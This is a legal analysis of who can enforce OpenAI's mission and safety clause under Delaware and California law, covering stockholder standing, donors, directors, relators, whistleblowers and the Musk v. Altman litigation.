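The delay matters less for people who already own stock. Section 367 measures a plaintiff's holding on the day of filing, so a former employee with $2 million in shares could wait for the listing and then sue over something the board did beforehand. But Delaware courts usually expect stockholders to bring claims for breach of fiduciary duty within three years. New buyers could not sue over what the board did before they bought, because section 327 of the corporation law generally requires derivative plaintiffs to have owned stock at the time of the wrong.

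### From inspecting records to a remedy

A stockholder who suspects wrongdoing usually begins by asking to inspect the company's records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. A stockholder with even one share can do this, but needs a proper purpose, such as investigating misconduct, and a credible basis for suspecting it. A detailed news report that directors had ignored safety warnings might be enough.

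Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Stockholders must now describe what they want and why with "reasonable particularity", and they normally receive only formal documents, such as board minutes, the materials directors received for a decision, and questionnaires about directors' independence. To see anything else, such as emails, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. If the company has not kept minutes, a court can order it to produce substitutes.

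This makes a case about the mission harder to build. A director who admitted that revenue had determined a safety decision would more likely do so in a private message than in the minutes.

A stockholder might still be able to use section 220 to read one important document, the unpublished contract that gives the SSC its approval right. The records open to inspection include agreements under section 122(18), which lets a corporation promise a stockholder that it will not take certain actions without approval. The contract looks like such an agreement because the company made it with the Foundation. The company could insist on confidentiality, however. The SSC's minutes belong to the Foundation, so a stockholder could see them only if the company's board had received copies.

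A small stockholder could also ask for the list of stockholders, to look for allies and reach 2%. Employees may have less access than outside investors, since private companies often make them waive inspection rights in return for stock. OpenAI's policy on this is not public.

The next obstacle in a derivative suit is the demand requirement. The claim belongs to the company, so the stockholder must either ask the board to bring it or explain in the complaint why asking would be futile. In *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a stockholder need not ask if at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially. Directors may be unable to do so because they gained personally from the wrong, face a substantial likelihood of liability, or depend on someone who gained or faces such liability.

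A plaintiff would have to disqualify five of the company's nine directors. Six have business ties to OpenAI or its market, but a court would not treat a director as conflicted over a safety decision just because that director's bank uses ChatGPT. The directors' protection from damages makes disqualifying them even harder, because directors who would owe nothing if they lost don't face the kind of liability that excuses a demand.

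If the stockholder makes a demand and the board refuses, a court will usually respect the refusal. If the suit goes ahead and succeeds, the court could forbid a planned action, order the board to reconsider a decision or declare that the directors broke the law. It probably wouldn't choose the balance itself, because the statute leaves that to the board.

### Whether the minimum covers the safety clause

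Section 367 applies to "any action to enforce the balancing requirement of § 365(a)". If a suit over the safety clause is a different kind of action, a stockholder with only a few shares could bring it today. No court appears to have decided whether it is.

The wording of section 367 favours the small stockholder. Balancing means weighing several interests, but the safety clause allows directors to consider only one. The duty comes from the company's certificate, which Delaware courts treat as a contract that stockholders can enforce. The California Attorney General's memorandum also describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a), a general corporation law provision that lets a certificate change how a board manages the company, and does not mention section 365.

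The purpose of the minimum supports the same conclusion. A high minimum makes some sense for the balancing requirement, which is so vague that almost any stockholder could claim the directors had struck the wrong balance. It makes less sense for a rule that directors can break only by considering something the certificate forbids.

OpenAI could reply that the clause is a form of balancing, since its wording implies the company weighed the three statutory factors in advance. Section 367 also covers "any individual, derivative or any other type of action", which suggests legislators did not want plaintiffs to avoid the ownership minimum by relabeling their suit.

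OpenAI could also argue that if the clause is not a form of balancing, it may be invalid. Under Section 365(a), the board "shall" balance three interests, and a certificate cannot override a mandatory statute. On this argument, the plaintiff either needs 2% of the stock or has no valid clause to enforce.

The plaintiff could reasonably answer that section 365(a) concerns how directors manage the company's business as a whole, so they can balance the three interests overall while deciding one class of questions on the mission alone. OpenAI would also find it embarrassing to attack a clause that it put in its certificate to win the attorneys general's agreement. Not For Private Gain assumed in May 2025 that a certificate could change the default duties of a PBC's directors, and the final agreements relied on the same assumption.

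The small stockholder probably has the better argument, mainly because legislators wrote section 367 to cover one named requirement and could easily have covered every duty connected with a public benefit. The answer would affect more than the ownership minimum:

| Issue | If the clause is part of the balancing requirement | If the clause is a separate rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue before a listing | Holders of at least 2% | Probably any stockholder |
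| What the plaintiff must prove | The directors were uninformed, conflicted or irrational | The directors considered a forbidden interest |
| Damages from directors with no conflict | None | Possible if they broke the clause knowingly |
| Need to ask the board first | Hard to avoid | Easier to avoid |

The last two differences arise because section 365(c) protects directors only when they fail to balance the interests the statute lists. Knowingly violating a company's certificate can amount to bad faith, and section 102(b)(7) does not let a company shield directors from damages for bad faith. Directors who faced real liability could not impartially decide whether the company should sue them, so a court would be more likely to let stockholders sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board to do so.

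### Investors' incentives

The stockholders who could most easily sue have the least reason to sue on behalf of the mission. If an early release raised the company's value by 1%, Microsoft's stake would gain about $2 billion. Microsoft also profits from OpenAI's technology, and Not For Private Gain notes that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property have extended to AGI since the restructuring.

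A large investor might still sue if it thought recklessness threatened its investment, because a serious accident could bring lawsuits and regulation that cost far more than a month's delay. But an investor with billions at stake can call the chief executive instead, and a public lawsuit could itself lower the share price.

Some investors have mixed motives. Amazon, for example, is also a major investor in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and might not mind if OpenAI slowed down. A court could refuse to let such a stockholder bring a derivative suit if the stockholder seemed to serve a competitor's interests instead of OpenAI's.

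Investors could also sue the board for giving the mission too much weight. Not For Private Gain cites a Reuters report that investors considered suing OpenAI's board after it dismissed Altman in November 2023. The present structure offers investors little help in court, because the safety clause and section 365(b) protect the directors. Fried and Reiter, who write from investors' point of view, conclude that the directors' duties do not reliably protect returns.

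Employee stockholders are harder to predict. Many joined partly because of the mission, and they are more likely than an outside fund to know when the company departs from it. But some hold most of their wealth in the stock. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, calls employees with equity "superstakeholders". Fried and Reiter cite it for the view that these employees will care more about profit than about the mission.

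The staff revolt of November 2023 fits that view, though loyalty to Altman and doubts about the board's reasons may also explain it. Even if most employees prefer profit, one who disagrees could sue alone after a listing, or if section 367 does not cover the safety clause.

### Voting directors out

Stockholders other than the Foundation can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12-month period. With nine seats, the limit is three directors.

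Commentators disagree about which shares count towards the two-thirds. Fried and Reiter count only those that the Foundation does not hold. Not For Private Gain describes a vote of all the stockholders and argues that the Foundation's own shares would make it harder for activists to remove a director it supported. The difference matters, assuming one vote per share and a Foundation stake of 22.3%:

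- If the Foundation's shares do not count, its opponents need about 52% of all the company's shares. They could just about manage without Microsoft, but almost every other outside holder would have to agree.
- If the Foundation's shares count and it votes no, its opponents need about 86% of the shares it does not hold. Microsoft could then block any removal by itself.

Investors are more likely to use this power against the mission than for it. Not For Private Gain warns that investors could remove directors who seem too focused on the mission. Fried and Reiter think the power has "little bite", because so many stockholders must agree and the Foundation can immediately appoint a replacement.

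Fried and Reiter are probably right about the formal effect. At Anthropic, by contrast, a large enough majority of stockholders can end the mission guardians' power altogether. But the power to vote against OpenAI's directors may still influence them. A two-thirds vote against three of them would be a public humiliation, and the chief executives on the board have reputations to protect. A director who expected such a vote might hesitate to delay a profitable model.

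The same power could in theory help the mission if the Foundation's board refused to remove a reckless director. But investors would have to vote overwhelmingly against their own financial interests, and the Foundation could reappoint an ally the next day.

### Small stockholders after a listing

A listing would let people buy OpenAI stock to enforce the mission. An advocacy group could buy $2 million in shares and sue over later decisions. It would need to buy the shares before the alleged wrong took place, and in a derivative suit it would normally have to remain a stockholder until the case ended. It could then sell the shares and recover the $2 million, less any fall in their price.

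Such a group might have trouble finding a lawyer. Stockholders' lawyers usually receive a share of the money they recover instead of an upfront fee. Fried and Reiter point out that a suit over balancing would normally recover no money from directors who have no conflict of interest. Delaware courts can order a company to pay a successful plaintiff's lawyers if the suit benefited the company in some other way, such as by leading to a new safety procedure. But such a benefit is hard to value, and a lawyer who lost would receive nothing.

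Lawyers would find suits under federal securities law more attractive. If the company misled buyers about something important and the share price fell when the truth came out, the buyers could sue for their losses. They would not need to own 2% of the stock, ask the board first or prove that a director broke a duty. A 1% fall in the share price of a company worth $1.25 trillion would cut its market value by $12.5 billion, although investors could recover only part of that.

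The IPO prospectus would carry particular legal risk because, under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company can be liable for an important false statement in its registration document even if it did not intend to deceive anyone. Courts usually regard broad aspirations, such as benefiting humanity, as too vague to mislead investors, but a statement that the SSC reviews every major model before release would be specific enough to test.

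These suits could encourage OpenAI to tell the truth about its safety practices but would not require it to keep them. The company could protect itself by warning investors that it might release models despite internal objections. Any damages would go to people who had bought the stock, and the company would probably bear much of the cost.

### Case law and scholarship

Delaware has had PBCs since 2013, but no reported decision appears to have found that a board failed to balance its duties. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter wrote that the state's case law offered no guidance on how to balance them. They relied partly on a 2022 law firm article, so they may have missed a recent or minor ruling, but OpenAI's directors have no leading case to follow.

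The lack of cases does not prove that PBCs keep their promises. Most are private companies whose founders and investors agreed on the mission, and the ownership minimum and weak remedies discourage others from suing. The rate of lawsuits is also hard to calculate. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) confirmed nearly 7,000 benefit corporations in public records but found no comprehensive list for Delaware. It also reported that no state made relevant changes to its existing laws on such companies in 2024 or 2025.

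*eBay Domestic Holdings v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware case about an ordinary corporation, suggests how a court might think about OpenAI. eBay owned a minority stake in the classified-advertising site Craigslist, whose two controlling stockholders adopted a takeover defence partly to preserve the site's culture of public service. The Court of Chancery struck the defence down because directors of a for-profit corporation could not use their powers to avoid increasing its value for stockholders. Delaware's public benefit corporation law removes that rule for companies like OpenAI, but it does not require directors to put the public ahead of stockholders.

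In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a stockholder in Meta argued that its directors should have considered how the company's conduct harmed its diversified stockholders' other investments. The court dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that company. This ruling would be an obstacle for a pension fund that sued OpenAI on the grounds that an AI disaster could damage the fund's whole portfolio. The fund would do better to rely on the PBC's duty to consider people its conduct affects, or on the safety clause.

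Scholars disagree about how directors will use their freedom. Fried and Reiter warn that mission-minded directors may sacrifice too much profit and damage the mission as well. They point to Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board tried to stop sales of its ice cream in Israel. Its parent company, Unilever, responded by giving the Israeli licensee what it needed to sell there indefinitely.

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA raises the opposite concern in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (abstract on LexBlog). The paper argues that Delaware designed its law for businesses that wanted to add a public benefit, but OpenAI used it to make profit a legitimate aim of an organization that began with a mission. Rules meant to protect directors who give up some profit for the public now also cover those who give up some of the mission for profit. Goldblatt adds that courts have no benchmark for judging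 how directors balance profit and mission.

Both arguments can be right about the law, because a weak duty leaves directors free to favor either profit or the public benefit. Goldblatt's argument better describes what OpenAI's investors will probably encourage. The criticism about benchmarks applies more to subjects outside the safety clause than to the clause itself, but commercial pressure can shape a company through many small decisions that nobody presents to the board as safety questions.

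### Minority stockholders in the release example

A suit over the balancing requirement would almost certainly fail in the release example. The directors had read the safety staff's advice, which shows that their decision was informed. On the stated facts, none of them had a personal conflict of interest, and a sensible person might approve of releasing a model that had so far injured nobody.

The stockholder would have a much better claim under the safety clause, but would have to prove the directors' motive. An inspection under section 220 might produce the staff's warning and the minutes of the board's discussion, but probably not the directors' messages about the competitor. If the evidence showed a knowing breach, all nine directors who approved the release could be liable, and the stockholder could reasonably argue that asking them to sue themselves would be futile.

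As in a derivative suit by the Foundation, the directors would have no loss to repay, but a court could order them to reconsider the model's safety without regard to revenue. A stockholder who wanted to stop the release would have to learn of the plan in advance and persuade the Court of Chancery to act within days or weeks.

Microsoft and SoftBank own enough stock to sue on any reading of section 367, but both stand to gain from the release. A current or former safety employee who owns shares is a more likely plaintiff, because they may know about the warning and care more about the mission than the share price. They could sue immediately if section 367 does not cover the safety clause. If it does, they would have to wait for the listing and own $2 million in stock by then, and the model might already have been in use for months.

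## Donors, former directors, employees and the public

Most people who care whether OpenAI keeps to its mission own none of its stock and hold no public office. Section 365(b) of Delaware's corporation law stops them from suing the company's directors, and charity law generally stops them from suing the Foundation's directors. Charity law makes exceptions for people close to a charity, but most are too narrow for a dispute about AI safety or require an attorney general's permission.

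### Why the public cannot sue

If every beneficiary of the Foundation could sue it, about eight billion people could. Each suit would cost the charity money meant for its purpose, and a hostile plaintiff could sue just to harass it. One plaintiff could also sue because OpenAI released a model too early and another because it withheld the model too long, with both claiming to enforce the mission. The Delaware Court of Chancery gave similar reasons for its rule in the Howard Hughes case.

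California is less strict about who can sue. Government Code section 12598 gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charities, which leaves some room for others. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a charity's minority trustees sue the majority without the attorney general's consent. It reasoned that the attorney general may not hear of wrongdoing inside a charity, and that trustees are too few to burden the charity with many lawsuits. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), Chief Justice Guerrero wrote that California has more than 110,000 registered charities. The attorney general told the court in that case that he could not "work alone".

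Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust. Besides the attorney general, the list includes the charity, its members, officers and directors, relators, and anyone with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets. A reversionary interest is a right to get property back if a condition is not met.

This list probably does not cover the Foundation, because it comes from a statute written for nonprofits incorporated in California. A plaintiff could instead rely on *Holt*, since that decision predates the statute, and argue that the Foundation holds its California assets in a charitable trust. But the memorandum applies Delaware law to the directors' duties, so even a California judge might look to Delaware's stricter rule on who can sue.

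### Donors

A donor who gives money away without conditions normally loses any say over it. The Howard Hughes ruling applied this rule to a charity's founder and his estate, and Delaware's courts still follow it. Wright (2026), a Court of Chancery magistrate, quoted the rule in *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc*, a case about a foundation whose founder and only director had died. His widow had given away about $80,000 in its name and wanted the court to backdate her election as a director to cover the gifts. Wright recommended refusing, partly because she had inherited no membership or other interest that would let her ask.

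A donor who attached an enforceable condition to a gift is in a better position. Suppose someone gave OpenAI $5 million in 2017 under a written agreement that it would publish the resulting research or return the money. That donor could sue if OpenAI did neither. But the suit would enforce the terms of one gift, not the mission, and OpenAI could probably end it by repaying the $5 million.

Musk relied on his position as a donor in his lawsuit. In January 2026 the judge left a jury to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its responsibilities to donors, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Future donors are unlikely to help much in enforcing the mission, because the Foundation now gets its wealth from its stake in the company and has little need to accept gifts with conditions.

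### Current and former directors

Courts are more willing to let a charity's directors sue, because directors know what it is doing and owe it a duty. The other directors may respond by voting the plaintiff off the board, as happened to Debra Turner at a foundation created by her late partner, Conrad Prebys. She opposed a settlement with Prebys's disinherited son that came to $15 million including taxes, and in May 2017 she sued the four other directors. That November they re-elected one another but not her. They then argued that she had lost the right to continue the suit.

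The California Supreme Court disagreed. Guerrero explained that a plaintiff must be a director when the suit begins but need not remain one. Otherwise, directors accused of wrongdoing could end a case by removing the person who brought it. If this rule applied to the Foundation, Kolter or Christiano could sue the dual directors and continue the case even if they lost their seats.

Delaware has no such statute. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director of a business corporation bring a derivative suit, because a stockholder could bring one instead. The Foundation has no stockholders, so that reason does not apply to it. OpenAI could reply that the attorney general can sue instead. The question seems open, and a Foundation director would have a respectable argument for being allowed to sue, particularly if the attorney general had refused to act.

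Under the rule in *Turner*, people who have already left the board cannot start a suit. The *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, an influential summary that does not bind courts, would let former directors sue if they lost their seats for trying to address the harm in question. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and left when he returned, might qualify to sue over the problems they were trying to fix then, though a court might now consider that claim too late. They would not qualify to sue over a model released in 2026.

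Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, also sued on the nonprofit's behalf as former "members", a status like a stockholder's but without ownership. Musk gave up his membership in February 2018, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). California's rule for members covers only transactions that took place while the plaintiff was a member, so Musk could not use it to challenge even the creation of the for-profit subsidiary in 2019.

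### People with a special interest

California courts sometimes let a private person with a "special and definite interest" in a charitable trust enforce it. Midpage's summary of *Turner v. Victoria* traces this rule to *San Diego Etc. Boy Scouts of America v. City of Escondido* (1971) and *Hardman v. Feinstein* (1987). Residents of a retirement home that a charity plans to close would be a natural example, because they are few and the charity exists to serve them.

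It is hard to find anyone in that position in OpenAI's case. A ChatGPT user has the same interest in the mission as hundreds of millions of other users. A laboratory that the Foundation has promised a grant has a definite interest in that grant, but not in how the company tests models. Hugging Face could sue the company for its losses from the July 2026 attack, but it would be suing as the victim of a business rather than as someone the charity set out to help.

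Delaware's Howard Hughes ruling does not discuss this exception. It excludes beneficiaries partly because none of them is "a certain recipient of aid", so a Delaware court might hear a suit from someone who is. But OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, which makes it nearly impossible for anyone to prove they are certain to receive aid.

### Suing in the state's name

A relator avoids the standing problem by suing under the attorney general's authority. This exception is the most likely to apply to the Foundation because California's attorney general already supervises it. Anyone may apply to become a relator but must serve the application on the proposed defendant, who has 15 days to object. The attorney general then decides whether to allow the suit.

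Even a successful applicant faces unattractive terms. A relator must promise, with the backing of guarantors, to pay all the costs of the case, and may be unable to recover lawyers' fees even after winning. The attorney general must receive every document, can rewrite the complaint, and can take over or drop the case at any time. Relators also appear unable to ask a California court to remove a charity's directors, as Guerrero noted.

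Delaware courts may be less willing to allow relator suits. In the Howard Hughes case, the court held that the estate's administrator lacked standing even with the attorney general as a co-plaintiff, but it did not consider a relator suing only in the state's name.

Musk and Zilis applied to be relators in California, but Bonta's office refused on 14 April 2025. The office did not see how Musk's action served the public interest, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). It also wrote that Musk appeared to want the charity's assets "for his own use", and that a relator generally "has no personal stake in the relief sought" (MLex, *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI*, 2025). Two months before the refusal, Musk had led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets.

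Musk's lawyers regarded the California attorney general's refusal to join his suit against OpenAI as preliminary, according to Harrison's *Musk may challenge California on any decision not to join suit* (2025). In June the attorney general's office declined to reconsider, saying it had "no statutory basis" for doing so (MLex, *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*, 2025).

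A failed application can also help the other side. OpenAI sent the refusal to the judge in Musk's case the next day, in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), and later cited it against other critics.

Musk had also tried to bring Bonta into the case as a plaintiff and, when Bonta did not respond, named him as a defendant. Bonta asked the court to dismiss him under the Eleventh Amendment, which generally protects states from suits in federal court (MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025)). California's statute on self-dealing by charity directors requires a private plaintiff to include the attorney general in the case, so other outsiders who sue under it in federal court could face the same objection. State court would be a safer choice.

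The refusal suggests the office would prefer an applicant with nothing to gain, such as a consumer group. But a relator has to pay for the whole case, and those who can afford a long lawsuit against OpenAI tend to be its competitors.

### Enforcing the 2025 agreements as an outsider

Outsiders might instead argue that the attorneys general made the 2025 agreements for the public's benefit, so the public can enforce them. Under *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), a California case, an outsider who benefits from a contract can sue to enforce it only if helping the outsider was a motivating purpose of the parties, and if allowing the suit fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

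Contracts with a government are especially hard to enforce this way. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), several companies had promised the federal government to train and hire unemployed residents of East Los Angeles. Residents sued when the companies did not provide the jobs. The contracts clearly described people like them, but the California Supreme Court held that they could not enforce the promise because the government had been pursuing a wider public purpose.

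California's memorandum with the Foundation looks even less promising as a basis for a suit by a member of the public. It gives the attorney general notices and regular meetings, which suggests that the state expected to enforce it itself. If any member of the public could sue, the attorney general could not be confident that settling a dispute would end it.

The best candidates would be teenagers, because the memorandum specifically mentions them, but a teenager harmed by ChatGPT would have a stronger claim under ordinary product liability law. The argument may fail in Delaware because the Statement of No Objection may not be a contract.

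### Campaigns, court briefs and whistleblowers

Outsiders can rarely sue, so they mostly try to persuade the people who can. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote to attorneys general about OpenAI five times in 2024. Its second letter drew on Musk's first lawsuit, as it explained in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. In September 2025, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* called the nonprofit a "rubber stamp" for the business. One of its examples was OpenAI's move from supporting AI regulation to asking the federal government to override state AI laws. This shift is fair evidence of commercial priorities, but a court would probably leave lobbying positions to the directors' judgment.

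Not For Private Gain (2025) warned in a May letter that the power to replace the company's directors would not be enough, because new directors would have the same duty to balance profit against the mission. The signatories, who included Page Hedley and Michael Dorff, a law scholar at UCLA, wanted the certificate to put the mission first. They also wanted either stronger powers for the nonprofit or a separate enforcement system, written into the certificate and as independent as the attorneys general. The separate system might have given someone outside OpenAI a direct right to enforce the mission.

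The April 2025 petition to Bonta came from a separate group. According to the Economic Security Project, EyesOnOpenAI asked him in 2026 for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the stock market listing.

| Who asked | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not For Private Gain | Put the mission above all other interests in the company's certificate | Only on safety and security issues |
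| Not For Private Gain | Let the nonprofit dismiss the company's directors and executives | Yes for directors; for executives, only by replacing the board |
| Not For Private Gain | Failing that, create an independent enforcement system in the certificate | No public sign of one |
| April 2025 petitioners | Move the charity's assets to independent charities | No |
| Public Citizen | Dissolve the nonprofit, or pay independent charities instead | No |
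| EyesOnOpenAI | Value the nonprofit's assets independently before the listing | No public sign that Bonta has done so |

Former employees also tried to submit a friend-of-the-court brief to the judge in Musk's case. Such briefs come from non-parties who think they can help the court. The former employees called the nonprofit's control a "fundamental safeguard". One limit of these briefs is that the people who write them cannot control how others use them, and OpenAI later quoted this one to defend its 2019 structure.

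Current employees can offer evidence that campaigners lack. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's staff agreements, which they said discouraged people from reporting concerns to regulators. OpenAI has a whistleblower hotline, but its reports go to the organization the employee is worried about. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general. It lets them sue over retaliation but doesn't let them sue to enforce OpenAI's mission.

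California's voters could pass a ballot measure giving private groups the right to enforce a charity's purpose. OpenAI would probably argue that Delaware law still decides who may sue a Delaware charity's directors.

### Whether outsiders changed the May 2025 plan

OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, less than four weeks after the petition and 18 days after Not For Private Gain's first letter. The petition and letter may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI was also under pressure from others. Meta had urged Bonta in December 2024 to stop the conversion, warning of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley" (Wall Street Journal, cited in The Markup, 2025). In March the judge in Musk's case had offered an early trial on his core claims. Most importantly, the two attorneys general were reviewing the plan and could have sued to block it.

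OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta dated 15 May, says that the nonprofit's board made its decision after "consultation with civic leaders" and discussions with both attorneys general. Not For Private Gain took the change as a sign that the board was "responsive to external concerns", but no public evidence shows that any particular letter changed the decision. The attorneys general probably had the most influence, and the campaigners may have helped by giving them arguments and making a quiet approval harder.

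There is better evidence of influence after May. OpenAI's letter describes the company's directors as balancing the three statutory interests, with no exception for safety. By October the certificate contained the safety clause, which gave Not For Private Gain part of what it had asked for. Here too, the attorneys general, unlike the coalition, had the power to insist on the change.

In its letter, OpenAI also defends its record, saying that it reported the 2019 restructuring to the California attorney general's office, that Microsoft never controlled the organization, and that it needed to give employees shares to attract talent. It compares itself to Mozilla, a charity that owns the company behind the Firefox browser. The comparison is good evidence that a charity can own a large business, but it does not show that OpenAI's charity supervises its business well.

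OpenAI's letter is less fair when it says the petition rests on "misconceptions" about a plan to end nonprofit control. OpenAI still had that plan when the petitioners wrote, and dropped it only ten days before replying. OpenAI also argues that its most powerful critics, including Musk, "stand to massively profit if OpenAI falters". That is a reasonable point about Musk and Meta, but it hardly applies to a consumer group or a labour leader, and a critic's motives do not determine whether the criticism is right.

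### Outsiders in the release example

In the release example, the safety employee who wrote the warning has the best evidence but no standing to sue the Foundation's directors, even under California's list, because an employee of the company is not an officer or director of the charity. To sue, a donor would need a gift agreement that covered model releases. Kolter or Christiano might have standing, but would first have to explain why their own committee had not objected.

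The employee could apply to be a relator. Bonta's office might prefer such an applicant to Musk, since any shares the employee owned would give them a financial reason not to sue. But the employee would have to pay for the case, and the model would be in use before the 15 days for objections had passed.

Giving the warning to California's attorney general would be faster and cheaper. SB 53 would protect the employee if their job involved assessing catastrophic risks and the warning concerned one, such as help with biological weapons. The law would probably not cover a warning that users might become emotionally dependent on the model. The employee could also tell Kolter or Christiano, who could ask the SSC to look at the release again.

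## Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023. His suit, *Musk v. Altman* (No. 4:24-cv-04722 in the federal court for Northern California), is the only case about OpenAI's mission to have reached trial. He lost on 18 May 2026 because he sued too late. No court decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, but the judge's earlier rulings on who can sue may help other plaintiffs.

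### The gifts and the alleged trust

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). He made quarterly payments of $5 million until 2017 and paid $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices until September 2020. Varona (2025), in *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, put the total at more than $44 million.

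Under California law, a charitable trust requires someone who intends to create it, property to put in it and a charitable purpose. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust. Musk said he gave his money on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source, meaning free for others to use and modify.

No signed agreement contained these conditions, so Musk relied on emails and OpenAI's founding statements. Fortune (2025) reported that at a hearing in February 2025, the judge said it was "a lot of money" to hand over "on a handshake". Musk's lawyer replied that Musk and Sam Altman had been very close at the time.

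Musk made 26 claims, including racketeering and antitrust violations. The judge dismissed some and postponed others, and Musk dropped his fraud claims just before trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). The two remaining claims against OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. Musk also accused Microsoft of knowingly helping them breach the trust.

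Musk changed the remedy he wanted only weeks before the trial. He claimed to be rescuing OpenAI's nonprofit, but in January 2026 he had asked for it to pay him more than $100 billion, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026). That was about 60% of the $167 billion in assets that the Foundation's tax filing reported for the end of 2025.

By the time of the trial, Musk wanted the court to direct the money to OpenAI's charitable arm, remove Altman from the board, and undo the for-profit structure. OpenAI called the change in his demands a "legal ambush", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026). The change came late, but the new request made much more sense as a way to enforce the mission.

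### The refusal to block the conversion

Musk first sought a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's planned conversion, which required him to show that he would probably win at trial. Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied it in March 2025 because she considered it a "toss-up" whether his gifts had created a trust. She rejected OpenAI's claim that there was "no evidence" of commitments to Musk, Courthouse News reported, but found the emails too weak to justify an injunction.

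Her order also said that if there were a trust, fairness would "certainly tip" towards Musk, because Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, took this as a signal that the challenge to the conversion could succeed if someone with clear standing brought it. A discussion titled *A judge has ruled that on the merits Musk is probably correct* includes the more cautious reading that her remarks about the public interest all depended on the existence of a trust, which she had not decided.

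The cautious reading fits the order better. Still, an attorney general would not have faced Musk's main difficulty, which was proving that his gifts created a trust, because the Foundation's own certificate dedicates its property to charity.

The judge also offered Musk an early trial on the charity claim, but OpenAI completed its revised restructuring before the case reached a jury.

### The rulings on a donor's standing

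In an October 2025 motion, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust for him to enforce. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the standing argument in January 2026 and left the existence of a trust to be decided at trial.

She relied on the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law. Its 1959 edition said that people who create a charitable trust could not sue to enforce it, but the current edition says they can. She concluded that California courts follow the current edition. She also cited a 2005 case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The university failed to appoint anyone qualified, and the court let the donor sue.

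OpenAI also objected that Musk had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, accounts in which a financial firm legally owns the money and the donor recommends which charities should receive it. The judge held that Musk had not lost standing by giving indirectly. The opposite ruling would have prevented many donors from suing, since such funds are a common way to make large gifts.

OpenAI argued that section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, which lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust, does not apply to a Delaware nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in a footnote because OpenAI had its headquarters, main activities and charitable assets in California. The list includes a charity's directors, so Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano could cite her ruling to sue the Foundation's other directors.

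Another court might disagree with the federal trial judge's reading of state law. That reading does not bind California's courts, and a Delaware court would have even less reason to follow it. The judge's order also does not discuss the California memorandum, which applies Delaware law to the directors' duties.

The judge found the evidence of what Microsoft's executives knew strong enough for a jury to consider the claim against the company. In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft replied that nobody had told it of any duty to Musk. Under the judge's reasoning, other investors might also be liable if they knowingly helped the Foundation's directors to fail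 the charity.

### Why Musk ran out of time

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. That period began when he discovered the breach, or when he knew enough that he should have. He filed the case on 5 August 2024, so this claim would fail if the period began before 5 August 2021. The judge's order applied a two-year limit to unjust enrichment, so the cut-off for that claim was 5 August 2022.

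The main events, most of them from the January 2026 order, were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk begins to suspect that he is being "swindled", by his own later testimony |
| August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for a for-profit subsidiary, and he does not reply |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the subsidiary; Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it |
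| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment, and writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| **5 August 2021** | **Cut-off for the charitable trust claim** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk files the case |

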